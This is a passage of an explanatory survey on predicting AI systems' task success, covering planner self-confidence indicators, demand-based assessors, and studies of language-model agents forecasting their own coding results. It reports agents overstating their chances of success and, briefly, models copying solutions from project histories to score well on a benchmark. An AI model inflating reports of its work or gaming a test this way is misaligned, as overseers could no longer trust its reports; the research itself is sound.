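Someone deciding whether to give a system a task may be able to predict its performance without the system's own account of how it works. If the system plans its actions with a model of the task, it can simulate the task many times and count how often it succeeds. If it has no such model, an engineer can train a separate predictor on its results from past tasks. Both methods forecast performance before the attempt without requiring the system to state its own odds. The next section covers systems that do state them.

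### A doughnut truck and a motorcycle gang

Israelsen and colleagues take the simulation approach in a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC). In their running example, a self-driving truck delivers doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it and steal the doughnuts. Sensors along the roads track the gang. Before each trip, a human dispatcher who does not know how the truck's software works can approve or cancel the delivery.

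The software plans the trip as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a series of decisions whose results are partly random. It has four parts:

- The states are the possible combinations of the truck's and the gang's positions.
- The actions are to go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put.
- The transition model gives the probability of each next state for a given current state and action. Earlier states make no difference, which is what "Markov" means.
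- The rewards are −100 for each step on the road, −1,000 if the gang catches the truck, and +1,000 for reaching the destination.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The planner looks for the policy with the highest value, which is the total reward it can expect when starting from state *s*:

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward at step *t*, and *γ*, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. On a small map, the planner can find the best policy by recalculating the value of every state until the values settle. Large maps have too many states for this, so the planner has to approximate, for example by simulating possible futures a limited number of steps ahead from the current state.

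The value is a poor guide to competence because it is an average and depends on the scale of the rewards. A policy that always earns 0 has the same value as one that earns +900 or −900 with equal probability, though a dispatcher may care a lot about the difference. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would multiply the value by ten without changing what the truck does.

### The five factors

FaMSeC therefore assesses the planner separately, using five factors:

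- **Outcome assessment** asks whether the policy is likely to produce results that meet the evaluator's standard.
- **Solver quality** asks whether the planner's approximations are good enough for this task.
- **Model and data validity** asks whether the planner's model matches the real world.
- **Alignment with user intent** asks whether the states and rewards capture what the user wants.
- **Past experience** asks what earlier attempts at similar tasks suggest, including attempts by other agents.

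Improving one factor can worsen another. Dividing the roads and time into finer steps makes the model more realistic, which should raise model validity. But the planner then needs more computing time to find a good policy, so solver quality may fall unless it gets that time.

Israelsen and colleagues have worked out how to calculate only outcome assessment and solver quality.

### From simulated trips to an indicator

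To assess outcomes, the software first simulates the policy many times from the same starting position and records the total reward *z* of each run, this time without discounting later rewards. The evaluator sets *z*\*, the lowest acceptable total. If *z*\* is 0, the truck has to arrive within 10 steps without being caught, because the penalties for 10 steps cancel the reward for arriving.

The software then works out how far the runs exceed the standard on average, counting runs below it as zero, and how far they fall short on average, counting runs above it as zero. These averages are called the upper and lower partial moments (UPM and LPM):

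$$\text{UPM}=\int_{z^*}^{\infty}(z-z^*)f(z)\,dz,\qquad \text{LPM}=\int_{-\infty}^{z^*}(z^*-z)f(z)\,dz$$

where *f* is the distribution of total reward in the simulations. Analysts in finance use the ratio of the two to compare investments. To get a number between −1 and 1, Israelsen and colleagues convert the ratio into the indicator

$$I_O=\frac{\text{UPM}^k-\text{LPM}^k}{\text{UPM}^k+\text{LPM}^k}$$

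where the constant *k* sets how steeply the indicator responds, and is 1 in their examples. In one example, the standard is 0 and the total is either −5 or +25, with equal probability. The UPM is half of 25, or 12.5, and the LPM is half of 5, or 2.5. The indicator is (12.5 − 2.5)/(12.5 + 2.5), or about 0.67.

The indicator differs from the probability of success, which in this example is only 50%. It can even be negative when most deliveries succeed. Suppose that in 60% of simulated trips the truck arrives after 4 steps, for a total of +600, and in the other 40% the gang catches it after 3 steps, for a total of −1,300. The UPM is 360 and the LPM is 520, so the indicator is −0.18. If the dispatcher requires arrival within 5 steps, *z*\* rises to 500. The same trips still succeed, but their margin shrinks to 100 and the shortfall in the failed trips grows to 1,800, so the indicator drops to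 −0.85.

Someone who only cares whether the truck succeeds can use a simpler version that ignores the size of the margins. With *k* = 1, it equals the probability of success minus the probability of failure, or 0.2 in this example. This value converts easily back into a probability, which can be checked against real results with the Brier score.

The full indicator accounts for the margins but may not show how large the possible gains and losses are. An equal chance of gaining or losing 1 point gives an indicator of 0, and so does an equal chance of gaining or losing 1,000. A moderately positive value could mean that small gains are likely and large losses very unlikely, or that small losses are likely and a huge gain is possible but unlikely.

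In one set of 10,000 simulated trips, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through, and the indicator was negative. The planner had used the best possible policy for its model, so the low value reflected the difficulty of the trip. On three other maps, again with the best policy, the indicator rose as the truck had more routes to escape the gang and reach its destination.

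### Checking the planner against a better one

A low value is harder to interpret if the policy may not be the best one. On the map with the most escape routes, Israelsen and colleagues stopped the planner early. Every simulated trip then ended below zero, so the indicator was −1. This forecast was right for that policy, but a dispatcher might have blamed the roads when the planner needed more time.

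Solver quality is meant to distinguish these cases. It compares the planner's policy with that of a trusted solver, a planner with more computing power than the truck has. The best possible policy would be the ideal reference, but if it were available, the planner wouldn't need to approximate. Engineers run the trusted solver in advance on a range of maps and record the mean and spread of its total rewards. They then train a surrogate model to predict this mean and spread for maps the trusted solver hasn't been run on. In the paper, the surrogate is a pair of neural networks trained on 341 randomly generated road networks.

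Before a trip, the truck simulates its own policy and compares the resulting distribution of rewards with the one the surrogate predicts for the trusted solver. The comparison starts from the Hellinger distance, which for two distributions *P* and *Q* satisfies

$$H^2(P,Q)=1-\int\sqrt{P(r)\,Q(r)}\,dr$$

The distance between the two reward distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The final score also depends on which distribution has the higher mean and on the size of the difference relative to the range of rewards on the training maps. Two distributions with means of 1 and 2 may not overlap if both vary little, but the difference hardly matters if rewards on other maps run from −1,000 to 1,000. The final score runs from 0 to 2, and a score of 1 means the truck's planner does as well as the trusted solver.

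Israelsen and colleagues also compared planners with a trusted solver without using the surrogate. On a map with 13 intersections, the trusted solver looked 9 steps ahead. Planners that looked at least 6 steps ahead did about as well, while those that looked no more than 3 steps ahead did much worse. On a map with 45 intersections, the trusted solver looked 25 steps ahead, and of the planners they tried, only those that looked 22 or 28 steps ahead matched it. A planner good enough for the small map was therefore not good enough for the large one. Surprisingly, a planner that looked just one step ahead on the large map scored 0.83. The researchers suggest that planners with moderate foresight lost reward because they detected enough danger to make them loiter.

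The method describes each distribution by its mean and spread alone, as if rewards followed a bell curve. This can fit poorly because deliveries tend to end in one of two very different ways. In the example where the truck earns either +600 or −1,300, the mean is −160, a total that no trip produces. Israelsen and colleagues admit the assumption can be unrealistic, but say it often captures enough to be useful.

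### Why a wrong model gives a confident forecast

Outcome assessment and solver quality both depend on the planner's model being correct. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that fuel prices rise and the gang starts saving fuel by waiting in ambush at places that are hard to escape from. Suppose the planner's model still has the gang roaming the roads, and the truck gets through in 80% of 10,000 simulated trips but would get through in only 40% of real ones. The simpler version of the indicator would then be 0.6, when the correct value is −0.2.

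More simulations would not help. With 10,000 runs, the 80% success rate would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but only for the simulated world, in which the gang roams. Solver quality would probably look fine too, because the trusted solver plans with the same model.

Model validity is meant to catch the mistake. One could check the truck's logs to see whether the gang's real movements are plausible under the transition model. But there are no logs before the first trip on a new map. During a trip, the software can check for movements that are very unlikely under the model and repeat its outcome assessment if it detects any. This could save the truck if the warning comes early enough, but by then the dispatcher has already approved the trip.

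The remaining factors are even less developed. Researchers have methods for checking whether a reward function matches a user's preferences, but Israelsen and colleagues know of none for checking whether the model includes everything the user cares about. They offer only ideas for assessing past experience. They also assume that the agent perceives its surroundings correctly, and their calculations are hard to apply to agents that learn a policy without a model that can be simulated. A later section describes the tests they have nevertheless run with human supervisors, using reports based on their two working indicators.

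### Describing tasks by what they demand

A record of real attempts can correct a forecast even if no one knows what is wrong with the planner's model. It also works for systems that have no explicit model of the task, including language models. An assessor learns from the record which task features are associated with success or failure. Its forecasts for new kinds of task depend heavily on how the record describes the old ones. If the record describes them by subject, for example, the assessor will have little basis for forecasting performance on a new subject.

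*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes each task by how much it demands of different abilities. Its test collection, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Every question has a level on each of 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or above. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. For example, the well-known puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

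The last two scales cover other sources of difficulty. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared before, which matters because a model may have memorised a common one. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to answer. If a model gets single additions right 95% of the time, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, although ten additions take no more mathematical skill than one. Zhou and colleagues also record the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

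The language model GPT-4o assigned all the levels, following written descriptions with three example questions for each level. On a sample that five people also rated, its agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. People can evidently understand the scales, but nobody has an independent measure of the true levels, so a more important test is whether the levels help predict success.

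### Ability profiles

To measure a model's ability on a scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which no other demand is higher and work out the model's success rate at each level. They then fit a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,s(d-a)}}$$

where *d* is the level of demand and *s* is the steepness of the curve. The ability *a* is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of the natural sciences. If *s* were 1, it would answer 79% of questions at level 3 and 33% at level 5.

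An ability is more informative than an average score because it depends less on the mix of questions. Llama correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions behind this curve. Copying the level-5 questions 500 times would lower its average to below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same.

A model's 18 abilities make up its profile, which one can compare with the demands of a new question. In a simplified example with four scales, Zhou and colleagues compare a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) to a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system has enough ability on three scales but falls two levels short on the second, so it will probably fail. Its surplus on the third scale does not make up for the shortfall. With *s* = 1, a model succeeds 12% of the time on questions two levels above its ability. The comparison also suggests using a system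 with more of the second ability or a question that demands less of it.

Zhou and colleagues call this causal explanation, but the test record alone cannot establish causes because demands often rise together. Across the collection, two pairs of scales have correlations above 0.8, so it is hard to tell which demand in a pair caused a failure. Finding out would require editing questions so that only one demand changes, then running the model again.

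The profiles still show that abilities that concern knowledge depend mostly on a model's size, and that models trained to reason at length before answering do better at logic and mathematics. These models apparently also do better at understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions test that. The demand levels also reveal problems with the benchmarks. One set of civil service exam questions is supposed to measure logical reasoning but makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities too, so a model may score low for reasons other than poor logic.

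### How accurate the forecasts are

Zhou and colleagues train a separate random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, for each of the 15 language models in the study. Each forest predicts success directly from the 18 demand levels and the guessing score, without using the ability profile. The profile can therefore suggest why a model is likely to fail, but it does not exactly explain how the forest calculated a particular probability.

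They compared this assessor with two others that work from the text of the question. One is a random forest that uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller Meta model, which they trained further to predict whether a given language model would succeed. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more accurate models given more weight.

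| Test | Score | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| New questions from familiar tasks | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Questions from new tasks | AUROC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Questions from new tasks | Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels discriminate as well as the fine-tuned Llama and give better calibrated probabilities. Once the questions have been assigned demand levels, training the random forest for one language model takes 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama.

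The demand-based assessor's advantage grows on new tasks. For o1, an OpenAI reasoning model and the most accurate in the study, it had an AUROC of 0.81 and a calibration error of 0.033, compared with 0.76 and 0.101 for the fine-tuned Llama assessor. When Zhou and colleagues held out entire benchmarks, the demand-based assessor's average AUROC fell to 0.75 and its calibration error rose to 0.04, while the other two assessors got much worse. Reasoning models became harder to predict than the others, with AUROC falling by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the rest.

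One reason the researchers give is that the collection has too few questions that are hard for the best models. Even at level 5, these models succeed fairly often, and o1 answered 84% of all questions correctly. The problem is likely to be worse with today's models, which would fail fewer of these questions and so leave fewer failures for an assessor to learn from.

### Predicting which tasks or which questions

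An AUROC of 0.84 across 63 tasks also does not show that an assessor can predict which questions within a task a model will get wrong. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in an easy task and 30 of 100 in a hard one. An assessor that only recognises the task would give every question in the easy task the same probability of success, and every question in the hard task a lower one. Of the 9,600 pairs of a success and a failure, it would rank 6,300 correctly and 300 wrongly, and tie on 3,000. Its AUROC would be 0.81, although it could not distinguish between any two questions from the same task.

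Holding out whole tasks only partly rules this out. The assessor can no longer memorise each task's success rate, but it may still infer from the demand levels that one task is harder than another. Averaging the AUROCs calculated within each task would show how well it distinguishes between questions from the same task. Without that average, the ADeLe results are good evidence that demand levels help in choosing between tasks, but weaker evidence that they help with individual questions.

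*PredictaBoard* offers some reason for caution, because most of its assessors did badly on a single benchmark. It collects the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and pairs each model with 12 simple assessors that see only the text of the question. Most assessors were about as good as guessing, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. Only a few came close to 0.15 on a version of the Brier score that gives 0 to an assessor that always states the model's average success rate and 1 to a perfect one.

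Text embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.805 on ADeLe, so ADeLe's wider range of tasks probably accounts for some of the difference. But the two studies used different embeddings and mostly different language models, and no PredictaBoard assessor took demand levels as input. Testing demand levels on the same questions and models would make the comparison fairer.

### Scoring a model and its assessor together

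*PredictaBoard* rewards both accuracy and predictability. It illustrates why with two cars. One always detects pedestrians by day but often fails at night, while the other performs better on average but fails at random. The first may be safer because its driver knows when to take over, but a benchmark based on average accuracy would rank the second higher. Ranking systems only by how well an assessor predicts their performance would not work either, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable.

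The solution is to score each model together with its assessor. One rejects the questions for which the assessor's forecast falls below a threshold, then measures the model's accuracy on the rest. Raising the threshold step by step produces the accuracy-rejection curve. This curve shows the largest share of questions that the pair can accept while keeping errors below a chosen limit. The developers call this share the predictably valid region.

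Suppose a model answers seven of ten questions correctly. An assessor ranks the questions from most to least likely to be answered correctly, and in that order the answers are right, right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong. With an error limit of 20%, the pair can accept the first seven questions, of which six are right. With a limit of 10%, it can accept only the first four. Because the assessor ranked a wrong answer fifth, the stricter limit reduces the region from 70% of the questions to 40%.

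The same thing happened on a larger scale in the experiments. The best pairs accepted a good share of the questions at an error limit of 20%, but the share dropped sharply at 10%, and at limits stricter than 5% it was close to zero for every assessor. Stricter limits are much harder to meet because the assessor has to catch far more of the errors. The best language model in the study answered about 750 of every 1,000 questions correctly. Even if an assessor rejects no correct answers, it has to catch at least 63 of the 250 errors to bring the error rate among accepted answers down to 20%, 167 to bring it down to 10%, and 211 to bring it down to 5%.

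The best pair at one error limit was often not the best at another, so users need to know how many errors they can tolerate before choosing a pair. The choice also depends on the kind of question. When the developers tested the assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, a different collection of reasoning problems, the regions were smaller and different pairs performed best.

These results are a low baseline because none of the 12 simple assessors uses the model's internal activity as it processes the question, although PredictaBoard allows this. The benchmark forbids assessors from using the model's answer, so that they can reject a question before the model attempts it.

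### What happens in a new situation

Simulation and test records suit different systems. A planner can forecast its first trip on a new map because it needs only a model of the task and a standard to meet. However, someone has to build that model, and assessing solver quality also requires running a trusted solver in advance. An assessor can work with any system whose successes and failures can be recorded, but it needs many results from that same system. After a language model is updated, its old record may no longer describe it.

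The two approaches also explain different things. A planner can distinguish a difficult trip from a poor plan by using both of its working indicators, and the dispatcher can change the route or the deadline to see how the forecast changes. An assessor based on demand levels can identify the kind of ability a language model probably lacks, but not what goes wrong inside the model.

In a new situation, a planner's forecast fails if the world no longer behaves as the model assumes, as when the gang turns to ambush. An assessor's forecast can fail even if the system has not changed, because the record may contain few similar tasks or the features may leave out whatever makes the new task hard. A small detail can make a task hard, such as the names "max" and "min" in the short program that Gemma 3 27B misjudged in Karvonen and colleagues' study. Changing the names would probably barely change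 the program's demand levels, so an assessor would predict nearly the same chance of success for both versions.

An engineer could withhold a forecast when a question's demand levels are far from any in the record, much as a novelty detector flags an unfamiliar image. This would catch an unusually difficult question or a strange combination of demands, but it would miss the program with the misleading names, because its demand levels are ordinary on all 18 scales.

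## How well AI models predict their own success

Researchers can also ask a model, before it starts a task, how likely it is to succeed. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that language models can partly predict which questions they will answer correctly. They trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to output the probability of a correct answer. After training on trivia alone, a model could also distinguish, better than chance, the arithmetic, programming and story-completion problems it would solve from those it would not. But its probabilities on these new tasks were poorly calibrated. To test whether models were learning how hard questions are in general rather than what they could answer themselves, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. The models predicted their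 own results somewhat better than each other's.

Those models had not been trained as assistants, and most of the questions were short. In later studies, commercial assistants state in words how likely they are to succeed, often on programming tasks, where automatic tests can check the result.

### Short coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. The newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from autumn 2025. The first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python programming tasks. The researchers showed a model one task, told it not to solve the task, and asked for the probability that it would succeed in a single attempt. They warned the model that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. In a separate run, the model attempted the task.

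The researchers turned off hidden reasoning for this experiment so that models could not solve the task while working out their forecasts. The results may therefore differ for models that reason before they reply, as many now do in ordinary use.

Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't, as measured by AUROC, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Only the Claude family showed a trend of improvement, with more capable models being less overconfident and seeming to have a higher AUROC. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models.

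### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

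The researchers built the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They replaced some tasks for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. They used each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks once. Half of the contracts were therefore solvable, and a model that accepted everything would break even.

GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing from its failures. It remained highly overconfident, kept accepting most contracts and roughly broke even. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting contracts about half the time, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. None of the models fully corrected its overconfidence, and even at the ninth contract all of them predicted success more than half the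 time.

Sonnet 3.5 earned more although its AUROC did not improve. To see how this can happen, suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of success for seven in ten of the solvable tasks and three in ten of the unsolvable ones, and 70% for the rest. Its AUROC is 0.7. If gains and losses are equal, a contract is worth accepting when the chance of success is above 50%. All the model's estimates are above that, so it accepts every contract and earns nothing on average.

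The model's correct probabilities of success are 70% for tasks it rates at 90% and 30% for tasks it rates at 70%. If it used these numbers, it would accept only the first group and earn an average of 20 cents per contract offered, or $1.80 over nine contracts. A perfect forecaster would earn $4.50. The model's estimates are informative but too high, like those of the sorting forecaster in the first section.

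### Consistent choices from inflated estimates

Barkan and colleagues describe the models' choices as approximately rational given their own estimates. To test this, they grouped each model's decisions by how much money it had at the time and looked for the cut-off in stated probability that best separated acceptances from refusals. These cut-offs accounted for nearly all decisions by every model.

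They then calculated how much each model seemed to value money. At the cut-off *p*, accepting and declining should be equally attractive, so

$$p\,u(w+1)+(1-p)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

where *w* is the model's current profit and *u* is the value, or utility, of that profit. Rearranging gives

$$u(w+1)-u(w)=\frac{1-p}{p}\,\big(u(w)-u(w-1)\big)$$

A cut-off of 75% implies that the next dollar adds a third as much utility as the one before. For all the models, each further dollar seemed to add less utility, which economists call risk aversion. The equation guarantees that utility rises with profit for any cut-off between 0 and 1, so the evidence for rationality is the consistency of the cut-offs, although the researchers also count the rise in utility as a sign of it.

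The consistency and the high cut-offs may have other causes. The models gave the probability and then the decision in the same reply, so the first may have influenced the second. The prompt also told them to decline any contract they were not confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, so their apparent dislike of risk may partly come from following these instructions.

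The difference matters when someone tries to correct the estimates. In the example above, the correct probabilities are 70% and 30%. With those estimates, the model would decline everything and again earn nothing unless it also lowered its cut-off from 75%.

### Forecasts during longer tasks

The third experiment tested ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems. The models worked as agents, meaning they could use tools to run commands and edit files. Each model had up to 70 tool calls per task, and after every call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Because these tasks are too long to solve in hidden reasoning, Barkan and colleagues could include reasoning models with their reasoning turned on.

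The forecasts mostly did not improve as the models learned more about each task, contrary to the researchers' expectations. All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after submitting their work than after their first tool call. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and in some cases did worse.

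The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting point. It rose because the models quickly became confident about the tasks they would solve. But they also slowly became more confident about the tasks they would fail, until the early difference in confidence had disappeared. Several of the models were again much better at telling successes from failures when the researchers asked them to judge their finished work.

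The models may have solved some of these tasks from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen some of its material in training. Their forecasts could therefore be more or less accurate on unfamiliar software.

The experiments also included no people, so they do not show whether the models are more overconfident than humans would be. Barkan and colleagues cite a study of trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which language models told their successes from their failures about as well as people did, or better. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, up to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 36 people. Most of the models scored clearly lower than the people on monitoring and judging their own thinking, but the models rated their confidence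 after answering rather than before.

### Before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested slightly newer models on harder software problems. They chose 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines in four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all 100.

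A second agent, using the same model as the agent doing the work, made the forecasts. It could read the files but not change them or run any code. Before the work began, it received only the task and the existing software. During the work, it received a record of what the first agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Afterwards, it received the finished patch (the proposed changes to the code). In another version, the researchers told it to search the patch for bugs before giving its forecast.

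| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All the average forecasts in the table are far too high. Before attempting the tasks, Gemini gave forecasts that averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Asking all three models beforehand would not have helped much either. They predicted the same outcome, success or failure, for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

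The models' forecasts of success fell as they worked. Claude's average dropped from 58% after a quarter of the steps to 37% halfway and 17% after three-quarters, which is below its actual success rate. GPT's fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. The forecasts fell in successful attempts as well as failed ones, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones. Stopping an agent when its confidence fell would therefore have ended many attempts that went on to succeed.

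This is the opposite of what Barkan and colleagues found in the Sonnet models, whose confidence rose as they worked. In their experiment, the agent doing the work judged its own progress, whereas here a second agent judged it after being prompted to consider signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so the cause of the contrast is unclear.

More surprisingly, Kaddour and colleagues report that forecasts made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made after it. The AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. They suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes the forecasting model more confident and draws its attention away from the task's difficulty. In one case, the model initially estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on a technical name it could not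 look up. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

With only 100 tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's intervals overlap just as much. The researchers find it suggestive that all three models differ in the same direction. But chance alone would produce that agreement a quarter of the time if the three results were independent, and they are not fully independent because the models worked on the same tasks. It is safer to conclude that seeing the finished patch did not clearly help.

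### Does searching for bugs add information?

Telling the forecaster to search for bugs reduced overconfidence for all three models. Across the models, the share of failed attempts given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. The search cost 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review.

When most attempts fail, however, anything that lowers an overconfident model's forecasts will improve its calibration. Subtracting 12 points from every forecast would do this without helping anyone find the bad patches. Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured separately how far the bug search lowered the forecasts for successful and failed patches. If the search lowers forecasts regardless of whether a patch works, they should fall by the same amount in both groups. If it finds real bugs, forecasts for failed patches should fall further.

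| Model | Drop for successful patches | Drop for failed patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, forecasts fell by almost the same amount for successful and failed patches and the AUROC did not improve, so the prompt seems only to have lowered the estimates. For Gemini and Claude, forecasts fell further for the failed patches, as they should if the search finds real bugs. In one case where the method worked, an ordinary review gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of success. The bug search found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information and reduced the forecast to 25%, and the patch did fail. But the difference between the drops is not statistically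 significant for either model (*p* = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), so the evidence that the search adds information is weak.

If a prompt only lowers the estimates, an engineer can get the same benefit more cheaply with Platt scaling, which converts each forecast *s* into

$$p'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to past results. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, it reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. An error of 0.01 is suspiciously low for 100 tasks, since chance alone moves a success rate of 35% by about 5 points in a sample of that size. The researchers probably fitted and tested the formula on the same tasks. Platt scaling also cannot improve the order of the forecasts. With an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected forecasts will mostly lie close to 35%, much like those of a forecaster that gives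 every task the same probability.

Models' overconfidence does not seem to come only from favouring their own work. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were both overconfident about their own patches and each other's. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points.

### Errors in the benchmark

A model could seem overconfident because the tests wrongly reject its correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some have tests that require details not given in the task, and others have incomplete or misleading instructions. An automated process with a final human check found 27.4% of the tasks broken, while experienced software engineers found 34.1% broken.

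If Kaddour and colleagues' sample had the same share of broken tasks, and the tests had rejected a correct solution to every one of them, the actual success rate would be the recorded rate plus that share.

| Model | Recorded success | Maximum if 30% are broken | Maximum if 34.1% are broken | Forecast after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 65% | 69% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 52% | 56% | 77% |
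| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 57% | 61% | 61% |

If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates for the whole benchmark, all three models are still overconfident. With the engineers' higher figure, Claude is no longer overconfident. A random sample of 100 tasks could also contain a larger share of broken ones than the whole benchmark. If 38% of the sample were broken, which is near the upper end of what one would expect by chance, GPT would no longer be overconfident either, but Gemini would still be very overconfident.

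But these maximums are very generous, because they assume that the models solved every broken task. If the models solved broken tasks at the same rate as sound ones, and the tests rejected all their correct solutions to the broken ones, the success rates would be 50% for GPT, 31% for Gemini and 39% for Claude, and all three models would be overconfident by more than 20 percentage points. Some broken tasks also have the opposite fault, with incomplete tests that accept partial solutions.

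OpenAI also reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task rejected all solutions, no model could score much above 70%. However, high scores may not always reflect skill. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

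As scores rise, overconfidence can also change even if self-knowledge doesn't. A forecast of 73% was far too high for GPT-5.2-Codex but would be too low for a model that passes 80% of the tasks.

Wrong labels also lower the AUROC. Suppose that a share *m* of the recorded failures are really successes, and that their forecasts resemble those of the other successes. If the true AUROC is *A*, the measured value will be

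$$(1-m)A+\frac{m}{2}$$

because the forecaster can only guess when both patches in a pair are good. If 30 of GPT's 65 recorded failures were really successes, the measured 0.58 after the work would correspond to a true AUROC of about 0.65. Claude's 0.64 before the work would correspond to about 0.74. The models may therefore discriminate better than they seem to, though still far from perfectly.

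### Hard for every model or for this one

A model can predict its own success well without knowing anything about itself if it can recognise tasks that are hard for every model. In the contract experiment, either all the models or none of them had solved each task. A model could therefore earn the maximum profit by judging general difficulty, and the experiment cannot show whether it knew anything about its own abilities.

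*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models to rank exam questions by how difficult they would find them. Larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning models did no better than the others. But the benchmark counted a question as harder than another if the model got only that one wrong. If the model got both right or both wrong, the question with the longer answer counted as harder. The reasoning models answered 88% of the questions correctly and the others 80%, so answer length decided most pairs. The ranking also did not separate questions that are hard in general from those that are hard for a particular model.

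Psychologists call the ability to assess and regulate one's own thinking metacognition. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) consider it still unclear whether language models really have this ability. For forecasting, it is more useful to ask whether a model's predictions of its own success contain information about that model that other models' results don't already provide.

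### Kinds of visual task

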